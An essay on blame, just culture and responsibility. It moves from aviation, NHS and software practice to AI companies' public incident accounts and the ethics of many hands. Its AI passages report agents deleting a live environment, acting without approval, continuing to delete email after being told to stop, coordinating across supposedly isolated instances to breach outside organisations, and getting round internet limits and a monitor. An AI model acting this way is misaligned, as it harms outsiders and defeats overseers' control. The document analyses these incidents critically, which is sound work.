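Two of his cases suggest how people react when they doubt it. After prosecutors took Dutch air traffic controllers to court over a near miss, incident reports fell by 50 per cent. In New Zealand, pilots faced manslaughter charges over a 1995 crash that killed four people, and prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recorder. Other pilots then began switching off their recorders, until a change in the law restricted the use of recordings. The Dutch figure comes from an article by Bert Ruitenberg of the international controllers' federation, which had an interest in the outcome. But the drop was large,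 and the New Zealand pilots' response is hard to explain except by fear of prosecution.

Removing the threat of prosecution may not be enough to make people speak up. Dekker describes an anaesthetist who gave the wrong drug from a drawer where two drugs lay side by side, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One paralyses the patient and the other reverses the paralysis. The patient was not harmed. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and knew about the danger, but none of them had raised it. Dekker takes this as a sign that they did not feel able to change their working conditions.

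### Blameless review at software companies

Software companies adapted these ideas for outages, when a website or service stops working. In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, drew on Dekker's work to describe its "blameless" reviews on the company's engineering blog. Engineers whose actions had contributed to an outage gave a detailed account of what they did, saw and expected to happen, and the company promised not to punish them for it. Google's engineers described a similar practice in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. Google's reviewers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recommend much the same assumption about the people who operate and manage AI systems.

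Suppose an engineer deletes a live customer database, believing it to be a test copy. A disciplinary hearing would establish that she typed the command. In a blameless review, her colleagues would ask what was on her screen, and might find that the live and test systems looked identical and that one person could delete either. They could then make the two look different and require a second person's approval for deletions. The engineer is the best source of information about what happened, but she would have good reason to withhold it if she expected to lose her job.

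Allspaw and the Google engineers described a practice they believed in but did not test it against an alternative. Their industry also favours it, because experienced engineers are expensive to replace and often build the systems they operate, so the people at the review can make the repair themselves. The woman at the bakery, by contrast, could describe the missing guard perfectly and still have to wait for the plant manager to buy one.

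### What hospital staff say about punishment

Many hospitals have adopted just culture policies, but their staff often still expect blame. The American government's hospital survey on patient safety culture covers whether staff feel their mistakes are held against them, whether a report feels like writing up the person instead of the problem, and whether staff worry that mistakes go into their personnel files. In the 2018 results, from 630 hospitals, an average of 47 per cent of answers on these items were favourable, the lowest score among the survey's 12 topics. Staff may fear more punishment than managers impose, but even a mistaken fear will make them hesitate to report.

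*How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted*, a 2023 study of one hospital trust in the English Midlands, found evidence of a fair process for handling incidents, but most staff did not know the term "just culture". The researchers observed five meetings and interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers, but no nurses or porters, who may see things differently. *In place of fear*, by the NHS managers' union MiP, also reports that the NHS is still struggling to put just culture into practice.

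### The Mersey Care evaluation

Mersey Care, an NHS trust that provides mental health and community care around Liverpool, had an unusually large number of disciplinary cases in 2014. It first tried to make the disciplinary process faster and better. When that did not reduce the number of cases, it replaced much of the process over 18 months with what it called a "Just and Learning Culture". Managers stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, removed judgmental language from policies, and replaced investigations of suspected offenders with conversations among everyone affected. Dekker calls this restorative justice, which starts from who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need.

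Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, in *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), compared the trust before and after the change:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two units | 66 | 37 |
| Requests for face-to-face counselling, per year | 283 | 378 |
| Salary costs per year, adjusted for inflation and acquisitions | £157 million | £148 million |

Staff reports of adverse events also rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues assume that the true number of events stayed about the same, and take the increase as a sign of trust among staff. That is plausible, but the period begins before the new approach, so some of the growth may have been under way already. The fall in suspensions shows that managers largely complied with the trust's instruction to stop suspending people, but it is weak evidence of a change in culture.

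The researchers estimated the financial benefit at £2.5 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the trust's costs. They put the saving in salaries at £4 million a year, added £1 million for legal and termination costs, and credited the programme with half of the total. They call the half share conservative but offer no evidence for it. The salary figure is also weak because most of the saving comes from a single year. Adjusted costs were £157 million in each of the two years before the change, then £143 million and £154 million. The researchers had also expected lower sickness absence to save £500,000, but an estimate based on the trust's sickness costs was about £110,000.

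The researchers interviewed the chief executive, other senior staff and the chair of the staff side, but not frontline staff directly, though they acknowledge that this would have been valuable. Two of the five authors were executives of the trust, and the other three, including Dekker, belonged to a consultancy called Art of Work. NHS England (2021) described the collaboration as a study "highlighting the economic case" for just culture. Northumbria University has since reported much larger effects at Mersey Care, with 85 per cent fewer disciplinary investigations and 95 per cent fewer suspensions while the workforce more than doubled. The university reported these figures when launching courses that it runs with the trust.

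A before-and-after study of one organisation can show that a policy is workable, but not how much of the change the policy caused. Mersey Care nearly halved its disciplinary cases in those units and staff went on reporting incidents, which is evidence against the fear that nobody will report errors if discipline is reduced. But a new manager, a national campaign or an unusually bad starting year could also explain some of the fall in cases. Staff at other NHS trusts answer the same national survey, so researchers could compare Mersey Care with trusts that had similar scores in 2014. The trust could also have introduced the programme at different times across its more than 80 sites, as Komaki and colleagues did with two departments of a bakery. Either study would need to count injuries to patients, which Kaur and colleagues did not report.

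### Workers put through the process

In *Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms: When the just culture policy gets done to you* (2020), Heraghty, Rae and Dekker examined five accidents after which employers had used punitive procedures, and analysed the views of the people involved. They concluded that the procedures damaged workers' mental health, the organisation's learning and its performance. The wording used in an investigation also affected whether people were willing to take part. The cases show that a policy meant to protect workers can feel like a trial to them, but five cases are too few to show how common this is. Without similar accidents handled differently, it is also hard to separate the harm done by the procedure from the harm done by the accident.

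The same researchers then tried an alternative in a construction joint venture, described in *Modifying an accident process and its justice system* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2021). The venture removed suspension and other punishment, collected several accounts of each accident, as the researchers had in their earlier experiment with accident reports, and involved workers in choosing remedies. The researchers report that these changes can improve honesty, engagement and learning. According to Hutchinson's summary of the study, which has the same title, people who were told they would not be punished were significantly more willing to speak honestly.

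The trial was meant to last a year but ended in its eighth month. Hutchinson reports that the client was "not in the same space", and that the client's safety team did not want to give up Reason's model, particularly the power to punish conduct that looked reckless in hindsight. A contractor that stops blaming its workers may therefore have to persuade its client to do the same.

### Accountability for workers and for leaders

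The usual objection to removing blame is that people take more care when they have something to lose. After a fire on a ValuJet airliner killed 110 people in 1996, the editor of *Aviation Week* defended the prosecution of mechanics who had failed to fit safety caps to oxygen generators, and wrote that there had to be "some fear" of prosecution. GAIN also favours keeping some punishment, but because employees would not find a blanket amnesty credible.

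Dekker answers that threats do not stop people from making errors, only from reporting them. He distinguishes backward-looking accountability, which involves punishment, from forward-looking accountability, which establishes who must fix the problem. Mersey Care likewise told the health regulator HCPC, in *How Mersey Care focused their workplace culture on justice and learning*, that its approach does not mean "anything goes". The argument about errors is strong, because fear cannot prevent slips. It is weaker for decisions people make with time to think, such as whether to buy a guard. Forward-looking accountability would oblige the plant manager to fit one, but he could ignore that obligation unless the bakery had some penalty for breaking it.

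Critics also worry that blameless reviews benefit leaders most. A review may correctly conclude that "the process lacked a check" and still leave out the director who refused to pay for one. But companies have reasons to keep blaming workers. On their podcast, The Safety of Work, the researchers Drew Rae and David Provan point out that a company that clears its workers is in effect admitting its own fault, and may pay more for insurance because of it.

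The case for protection from punishment is stronger for the woman at the rollers than for the plant manager. Only she can say what she saw and why she reached in, so punishing her deprives the bakery of information it can't get elsewhere. The plant manager's refusal to buy the guard should be in the purchasing records, which an investigator can read whether or not he cooperates. But if the maintenance supervisor asked for the guard in conversation, there may be no record, and a plant manager who expects to be dismissed for refusing has a strong reason to say that nobody asked.

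## How AI developers have explained their own incidents

The software industry developed the blameless review, but companies usually keep these reviews internal. An AI developer that explains an incident in public is often answering users, journalists or another company that has already noticed the problem. xAI, Amazon and Meta have each pointed to a member of their own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, have said more about how their own controls failed.

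Most of the staff involved are engineers, and a single engineer can change a product that millions of people use. That gives them far more power than most frontline workers have. But they rarely decide how many people must check a change, what a new tool has permission to do or how soon a model is released. When a company attributes an incident to one engineer's mistake, it leaves out the people who make those decisions.

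### The new employee at xAI

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. xAI gives it standing instructions in a system prompt. In February 2025, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, replied on X that an employee had made the change without asking. He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI, a competitor, and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (post reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump*, 2025).

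The remark treats the employee's judgement as the only safeguard and suggests that the bad judgement came from somewhere else, though newcomers do have to learn how a group works. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), Babuschkin added that the employee had thought the change would help, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote. But it was members of the public who caught the problem, because they could read the instructions, and by then Grok had already started to follow them.

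In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and the chatbot began to answer unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" that violated its "internal policies and core values" and said the change had bypassed an existing review process. The company promised checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub.

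Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made the change, but the company did not name the employee or publish the wording. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* points out that chatbots are unreliable sources because they can invent plausible answers. The same article says that xAI also blamed the unauthorised change when Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

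The May incident shows that Babuschkin's explanation in February left out something important, though it doesn't prove him wrong about the employee. If the problem had been a newcomer who didn't understand the company, it should have ended when that person learned or left. But 80 days later, one person could still change what Grok told the public. xAI has not said whether it was the same employee. If it was, the culture had not sunk in after nearly three months, and if it was someone else, the problem was not confined to one recruit.

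The May statement does not specify when xAI began to require review. If the requirement already existed in February, the first employee had avoided it, and the company had a warning that others could too. If xAI introduced it afterwards, the company had recognised that a check was missing, although its co-founder had publicly said the system was working. A rule enforced by software would have stopped both changes, whatever either employee thought of the company's values.

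The second employee may still deserve more blame than the first. Getting round a review suggests a deliberate act, more like the baker wedging a guard open for a bet than the one reaching into unguarded rollers. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing how hard the review was to avoid.

### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon's dispute was over Kiro, a coding agent that can write code and change running systems. In mid-December 2025, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, AWS, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported early in 2026 that engineers had let Kiro deal with a problem on its own, and that it had decided to delete and rebuild a working environment. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of those people as calling the outages "small but entirely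 foreseeable".

Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, no customer had asked about the interruption, and a second outage described in the report had never happened. According to a commentator's blog, Last Week in AWS, the failure was in Amazon's mainland China region, and Amazon published two corrections to Financial Times reporting within three weeks, the second about incidents on its shopping site.

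Amazon's point that any tool could have deleted the environment is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Kiro turned against its users. Gizmodo objects that a person could have made the error but an AI agent did. If Amazon is right, the hazard existed before anyone switched Kiro on, and the people responsible for access to AWS had left it there. That makes the organisation's share of the responsibility larger, though Amazon does not draw that conclusion in its statement.

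According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times found that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody had to approve their changes. Amazon has since made a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems. This rule applies to everyone with access, so it fits poorly with an explanation based on one user's error.

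The phrase "user error, not AI error" offers a choice between an engineer and a machine, as Nyilasy and colleagues did in their experiments. It leaves out Amazon's managers, who had some part in this because they wanted engineers to use Kiro. Gizmodo reports that the company steered staff towards Kiro and away from competing tools that some preferred. Huang (2026) says in a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, that Amazon had set a target weeks earlier for engineers to use Kiro for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work.

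The 80 per cent target could refer to the share of each engineer's work done with the tool, as Huang says, or to the share of engineers who use it in a given week, which would put much less pressure on anyone. Neither version shows that the target led these engineers to leave Kiro unsupervised. But an employer that measures how much its staff use a tool has some responsibility for how they use it, as the Sydney railway did when it measured its drivers' punctuality.

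In March 2026 Meta explained an incident involving an in-house AI agent. An engineer had asked the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. According to Futurism, the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who acted on it gave other engineers almost two hours of access to sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident at the second-highest level on its internal severity scale, and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

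A Meta spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot. The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks".

The spokesperson was probably right that a check would have prevented the incident, but so would other changes. The software could have held the agent's answer until the person who asked for it approved it, or required a second person to confirm a change that opened private data to more people. A disclaimer in a footer is near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, since it works only if a busy reader remembers what it means. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in a hospital, where a chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not take and the hospital blames the nurse for failing to catch the error,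 because her job now includes checking the chatbot.

"Known better" also assumes that people who understand AI agents can avoid such trouble. A month earlier Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, had told an agent sorting her email to suggest deletions but do nothing until she agreed. Huang writes that the agent's memory system dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting messages and kept going after she ordered it to stop, until she ended the program by hand. The failures differ, since her agent acted against instructions and the other gave bad advice. Still, if an expert could not restrain an agent with a clear instruction, an engineer's lack of knowledge is a weak explanation of why things go wrong.

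### Breaches during tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Published explanations differ on whether to describe the break-in as something the agents did, something engineers allowed, or something the organisation had made likely.

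METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, focused on the agents' conduct in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Like BP's first team at Texas City, which examined only the events of two shifts, investigators with this focus will learn a lot about the last stage of an incident and less about the decisions that came before it.

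An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew on accounts by OpenAI and METR and concluded that the failure was chiefly human. Townhall (2026), a conservative American site that opposes broader regulation of AI, summarised the article with approval. OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safety restrictions for the test. According to Townhall, engineers recognised that the model was exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. The site also described the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times. This is compatible with METR's findings, because copies of one model can still exchange messages and work together.

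"Human failure" is as ambiguous as "poor safety culture". It could refer to the engineers who watched the test or to whoever approved running it with the restrictions off. Townhall first attributes the decisive failures to the engineers who disabled the safeguards and let the experiment continue, but ends by asking why "the people in charge" allowed it.

The accounts also differ on what the engineers knew. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says the model broke into Hugging Face without anyone knowing. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) supports this for the break-in itself, since the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face a week earlier. Both versions could be true if engineers saw the first step, inside OpenAI's own network, and missed the rest.

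Blame depends partly on whether anyone was watching. An engineer who sees a model exploit a weakness and lets it continue is in a similar position to the supervisor who walks past the turning rollers every night, though the engineer may have been told to let the test run. If nobody was watching when the agents reached another company, the fault lies more with the people who decided how closely to monitor the test.

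OpenAI tightened its security after July, but in September it reported another failure. A model in training had got round limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, though its designers had intended it to. OpenAI thus attributed the failure to one of its own controls. A company that wanted to blame its staff could have asked why those who received the alert had not acted sooner.

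Anthropic also accepted fault for its own arrangements, admitting that a configuration error had switched off its safety protections, according to 凤凰网. In July it had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Amazon's incident also involved a misconfiguration. Amazon called it user error, while Anthropic presented its own as the company's mistake, although someone at each company must have chosen or overlooked the settings.

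This doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI are more willing to accept blame than Amazon or Meta. In a breach during testing, the company has designed the test, built the model and harmed an outsider. No single employee's act stands out, so it would be hard to attribute the breach to one engineer who failed to check something. At both Amazon and Meta, an engineer's decision came immediately before the damage.

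### What the companies changed

The hierarchy of controls also offers a rough way to compare the companies' measures.

| Company | Measure | Nearest level in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, after May 2025 | Checks to stop employees changing Grok's prompt without review | Engineering control if software blocks the change, administrative control if it is only a rule |
| Amazon | A colleague's review before access to live systems | Administrative control |
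| Meta | A footer that labels answers from a bot, in place before the incident | Administrative control |
| OpenAI | Monitoring meant to shut down a model automatically | Engineering control, which did not work in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Pauses in training | Elimination, while a pause lasts |
| Anthropic | A halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause in some riskier training | Elimination, while they last |

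The last row comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI's pauses include one it announced after the September failure, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

Some of these measures suggest that a company that blames an employee won't necessarily just retrain him. Amazon blamed a user but then changed the rules for everyone, and xAI's second statement focused on review and monitoring. Only xAI's February reply treated the matter as closed once somebody had undone the change, though Meta's quoted statement mentions no new measure. Measures aimed at the system can also fail, as OpenAI found in September, so a repeated incident doesn't by itself prove that the first explanation was wrong. The evidence against xAI's first explanation is stronger because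 the second incident happened the same way, when one employee edited the prompt.

### David Robinson's account of OpenAI's culture

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped to draft the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Robinson used "culture" to describe how the people who run AI companies make decisions, whereas Babuschkin had used it to describe what a junior employee lacked.

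Robinson traces the problem to "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence", as quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. He argues that such people begin by assuming they can solve problems as they arise. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

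Robinson's argument depends on whether one of those failures could be permanent. He cites Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and written that there was a real near-term risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. If Christiano is right, Robinson argues, a company can't rely on learning from its mistakes, because it couldn't correct anything after the worst one. It would have to get things nearly right the first time.

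Someone who thinks the risk is remote could accept everything Robinson says about culture and still prefer trial and error, because small failures in use reveal faults that tests miss. People who agree with Christiano have much less reason to prefer it. So Robinson may be describing the method accurately even if his conclusion about it is wrong.

Others could check Robinson's claim that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of controlling risk in the financial system. Hiring such people is up to those who set budgets and approve posts. Robinson wants AI companies to adopt the overlapping safeguards and slow planning of those industries, so that an ordinary human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies work with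 "far less redundancy and rigor than this". He also wants new research on how to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

Robinson's explanation is close to what Hopkins wants from the concept of culture. It starts with a pattern of conduct and moves up to the release schedule and the choice of staff. If Robinson had made only the point in his essay's title, an OpenAI executive could have responded by training the engineers in humility.

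OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving the monitoring that catches bad behaviour during training. The pauses support OpenAI's account, but the best-known ones came after a failure, which is how Robinson says the company works.

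He is one witness, and he took part in the work he criticises. Many readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suspected him of speaking out only after he had made his money, and others wanted anyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose their shareholding. His finances might explain when he spoke, but they have no bearing on how many nuclear safety specialists OpenAI employed.

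### Warnings from research on disasters

Kroll and colleagues call the passing of responsibility down an organisation "Kick the Can". Designers leave a hard decision to operators or users, and can then blame a bad outcome on misuse or a failure to follow procedure. The article compares this with early factories, where owners and machine makers blamed injuries on careless workers. A better principle, in print by 1915, was to build a machine so that its operator cannot continue until she has performed the safe act. At Meta, that would mean software that keeps private data closed until somebody has confirmed the change by a second route.

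The same article argues that much work on AI safety, including monitoring after release and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), also pushes the control of risk down to operators and users. This criticism fits a footer that tells employees to beware of a bot, since the footer depends on the reader. It fits automatic shutdown less well, because shutdown, when it works, doesn't depend on the user or the engineer on duty.

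Elish's moral crumple zone is central to this argument. But Kroll and colleagues overstate one example when they write that the Chernobyl investigation found no deviation from procedure by the operators. INSAG-7 confirmed the breach of the reactivity margin. Designers can pass responsibility to operators even when the operators made mistakes.

Huang's essay explains how an AI agent can make it easier to blame frontline workers. A person approves a task, such as fixing a fault, and the agent then carries out many operations. Each may look reasonable, and the harm appears only in the outcome, which nobody approved. A record could list 47 approvals by a user without showing where they led. On Huang's account, engineers at Amazon authorised help with code, but nobody authorised the agent's judgement that deleting a live environment was the right repair. Investigators who ask who gave the agent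 too much freedom will usually identify the last person who clicked "yes".

Barkett and colleagues direct attention to the organisation. They apply the normalisation of deviance, Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to treat warning signs as normal before the Challenger disaster. In their version, four things make an organisation drift towards failure:

- Pressure to deliver makes people treat safety checks as an obstacle.
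- Past success gives false assurance about the next attempt.
- The division of work keeps warnings from those who could act on them.
- Outside overseers lose their independence.

xAI's reply in February 2025 is a small example of the second. Users had found a bad instruction quickly and nothing terrible had followed, so the co-founder took the episode as proof that the system worked.

According to Barkett and colleagues, this drift does not require bad faith, because competent people can sincerely believe that a risky practice is safe. That would protect an engineer from the charge of carelessness, but it would also protect an executive, so the problem of many hands returns at a higher level. The paper does not measure how common such drift is. The researchers chose its three cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, because investigators had documented them thoroughly.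 All three ended badly, so companies that drifted without a disaster would not appear.

They recommend safety staff who can stop a launch and who do not report to the managers responsible for it. They also want independent investigators modelled on the NTSB, and anonymous no-fault reporting like the system NASA runs for pilots.

Judging by their published policies, AI developers seem far from the first of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who could make or veto the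 final decision.

These scores measure what a document commits a company to, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. The scores still matter for blame. If a policy doesn't specify who decides whether a model is safe enough to test or release, an investigator will struggle to find that person afterwards, while computer logs will show exactly which engineer ran the command. Appointing a risk executive would help only if that person could stop a launch. Otherwise the executive would be what Sally Yates called the "vice president in charge of going to jail", someone appointed to take the blame.

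The same study notes that a Californian law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework. The company would pay the fine. What counts as a violation remains unclear, and a company can lower its risk of a fine by making fewer commitments in its framework.

### Who has been penalised

The companies have said much more about causes and remedies than about penalties. When xAI explained the May 2025 incident, it did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* observed. Amazon and Meta mentioned no discipline in their statements, and the engineers they described may have received a warning or nothing at all. Mint reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left before Robinson did. His departure, like the changes at the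 top of BP after Texas City, is hard to interpret because people leave senior posts for many reasons.

OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees in the autumn of 2026. The Wall Street Journal had reported on 2 October that three researchers working on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) were leaving. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules on access to it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a serious step.

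No public evidence connects these dismissals to any of the incidents, and Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no link with Robinson's resignation either. The case would have nothing to do with safety if the three had passed trade secrets to a competitor, but it would resemble the disciplining of workers who report injuries if they had revealed a hazard that OpenAI was concealing. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing what the information was.

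The known incidents are also a skewed sample. Users exposed both xAI incidents, journalists obtained internal information about those at Amazon and Meta, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on itself before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source. Incidents that a company noticed first and fixed quietly would rarely reach the public, and the company may have handled them differently.

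A company's public statement may also not reflect what it concluded in private. AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but never published it. Amazon says it reviews every such event, whatever the effect on customers, through a process called Correction of Error. The unpublished report might name an engineer, or it might criticise the managers who gave Kiro its permissions. After Texas City, BP blamed the unit's staff more in its press statements than its investigators did in their recommendations.

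## What engineers and researchers owe when their organisation is at fault

An inquiry may rightly conclude that an accident came from a company's budgets, deadlines and missing checks. But individual people drew up the budget, signed the test report, and saw a warning without acting on it. That conclusion doesn't settle whether each of them did wrong, or what they should have done instead.

### Finding individuals among many hands

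The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) is about governments, where many officials have a part in each decision. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that official had caused and chosen to do. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything or to hold the organisation responsible as a whole.

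Thompson returned to the subject in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). He observes that a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and that people then stop looking for anyone else responsible. When the organisation alone is blamed, its members are treated as either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever they did. Thompson accepts fining organisations but objects to stopping there, because individuals still have to carry out the reforms and need a reason to behave differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a related worry, that blaming a group may be unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm.

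Thompson identifies responsible individuals by describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused a massive oil spill, but somebody caused the failure to take the usual precautions at the well. At the invented bakery, it is easier to say who refused to buy the guard than who crushed the woman's hand. He admits that even after investigators have given everyone a fair share of blame, those shares may not account for all the harm.

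Some philosophers doubt that this gap in responsibility is real. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick" and attribute them mainly to the method used to reach them. An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute to ask whether her own part in a failure was wrong.

Thompson criticises the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding the question of who was responsible. Its members deliberately blamed no individuals, and a co-chair later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. They blamed a "failure of imagination", among other things, and wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson objects that nobody can redesign a job from such a report. The same objection applies to a blameless review that ends with "the process lacked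 a check". He thinks investigators need to know who did what, even if they punish nobody.

Assigning responsibility for past failures often isn't enough, because the people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint named overseers after a disaster to monitor the organisation's structure and change it when necessary. He concedes that this involves even more people, but if the overseers neglect their task, it will be clear whom to blame.

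### Four excuses

Thompson holds that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. An employee who says "I followed orders" is claiming compulsion, and one who says "I did not know" is claiming ignorance. One who says "my part made no difference" or "someone else would have done it" is denying that she helped to cause the outcome.

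The psychologist Albert Bandura studied why such excuses are attractive. He used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid judging their conduct by their own standards, and set out eight of them in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). They include passing responsibility up to a superior and spreading it across a group. In an experiment that he and two colleagues published in 1975, students chose stronger electric shocks for other people when a group shared responsibility than when each student answered for his own choice. The shocks were not real. Another way is blaming the victim, so a manager who calls an injured worker careless may be easing his own conscience as well as protecting the company. Any of these excuses may still be true in a particular case.

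Whether an order excuses someone depends on what they would lose by refusing and who would suffer if they obeyed. The laundry workers in Massachusetts could lose their jobs if they waited for maintenance to clear a jam, and clearing it themselves put their own hands at risk. An AI engineer whose manager tells her to let a risky test continue can usually find another job, and the people at risk are outsiders who never agreed to the test. She remains responsible for carrying out the order, even though her manager is responsible for giving it.

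In a 1975 essay, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that one person's actions make no difference. The journal *Etyka* published the essay in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person has caused a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

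The principle does not apply to elections, where a candidate either wins or loses and one vote almost never decides the result. Safety work includes both kinds of case. A team that drops one test before each release reduces the margin of safety a little every time, like the bandits with their beans. A launch meeting that decides by majority is more like an election, because if five of six managers have already voted yes, the sixth can truthfully say that his vote changed nothing.

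The American philosopher Christopher Kutz answers the sixth manager in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would still have burned if any one of the thousands of airmen had stayed behind, but none of them could say for that reason that the raid had nothing to do with him. The sixth manager likewise intended to take part in approving the launch. Kutz's principle is hard to apply at the edges of an organisation. A canteen cook helps the company to function, but hardly anyone would say that she took part in the launch decision.

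**Someone else would do it.** Glover tests this excuse on a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons. The scientist thinks that nobody should do the research, but knows that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Because Glover judges acts by their consequences, he takes the argument seriously. He replies that the scientist has left some consequences out:

- If he refuses, he can do something useful instead.
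- His refusal may make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion.
- He can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he will have to keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of his life.

One refusal may also encourage others, which Glover calls a spiral. He accepts that these reasons may not be enough, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good enough reason to take the job. Some people would still refuse because they believe that even if evil comes into the world, it should not come through them. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, and suspects that it can lead people to protect their own moral purity at others' expense.

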